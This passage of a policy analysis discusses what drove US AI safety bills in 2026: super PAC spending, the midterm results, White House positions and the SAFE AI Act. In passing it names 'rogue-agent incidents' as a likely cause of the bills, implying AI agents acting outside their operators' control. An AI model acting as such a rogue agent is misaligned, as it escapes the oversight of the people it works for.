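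There is little reason to credit the super PACs with these bills. All the main sponsors were already in Congress, and Schiff was not up for election in 2026. The rogue-agent incidents explain the bills at least as well as the money does. The election results may still influence Congress, depending on how members interpret them. Trahan (2026) argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that voters had backed AI safeguards in the midterms. If enough of her colleagues agree, Leading the Future's threats will carry less weight, whether or not AI decided any race.

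The White House is also likely to be an obstacle to the bills. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, predicted that President Trump's veto power would push Congress towards lighter rules. The administration has since become somewhat stricter, and a White House task force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Even so, only one of the bills, the SAFE AI Act, has a Republican sponsor, and most of its provisions would take effect only 18 months after it became law.
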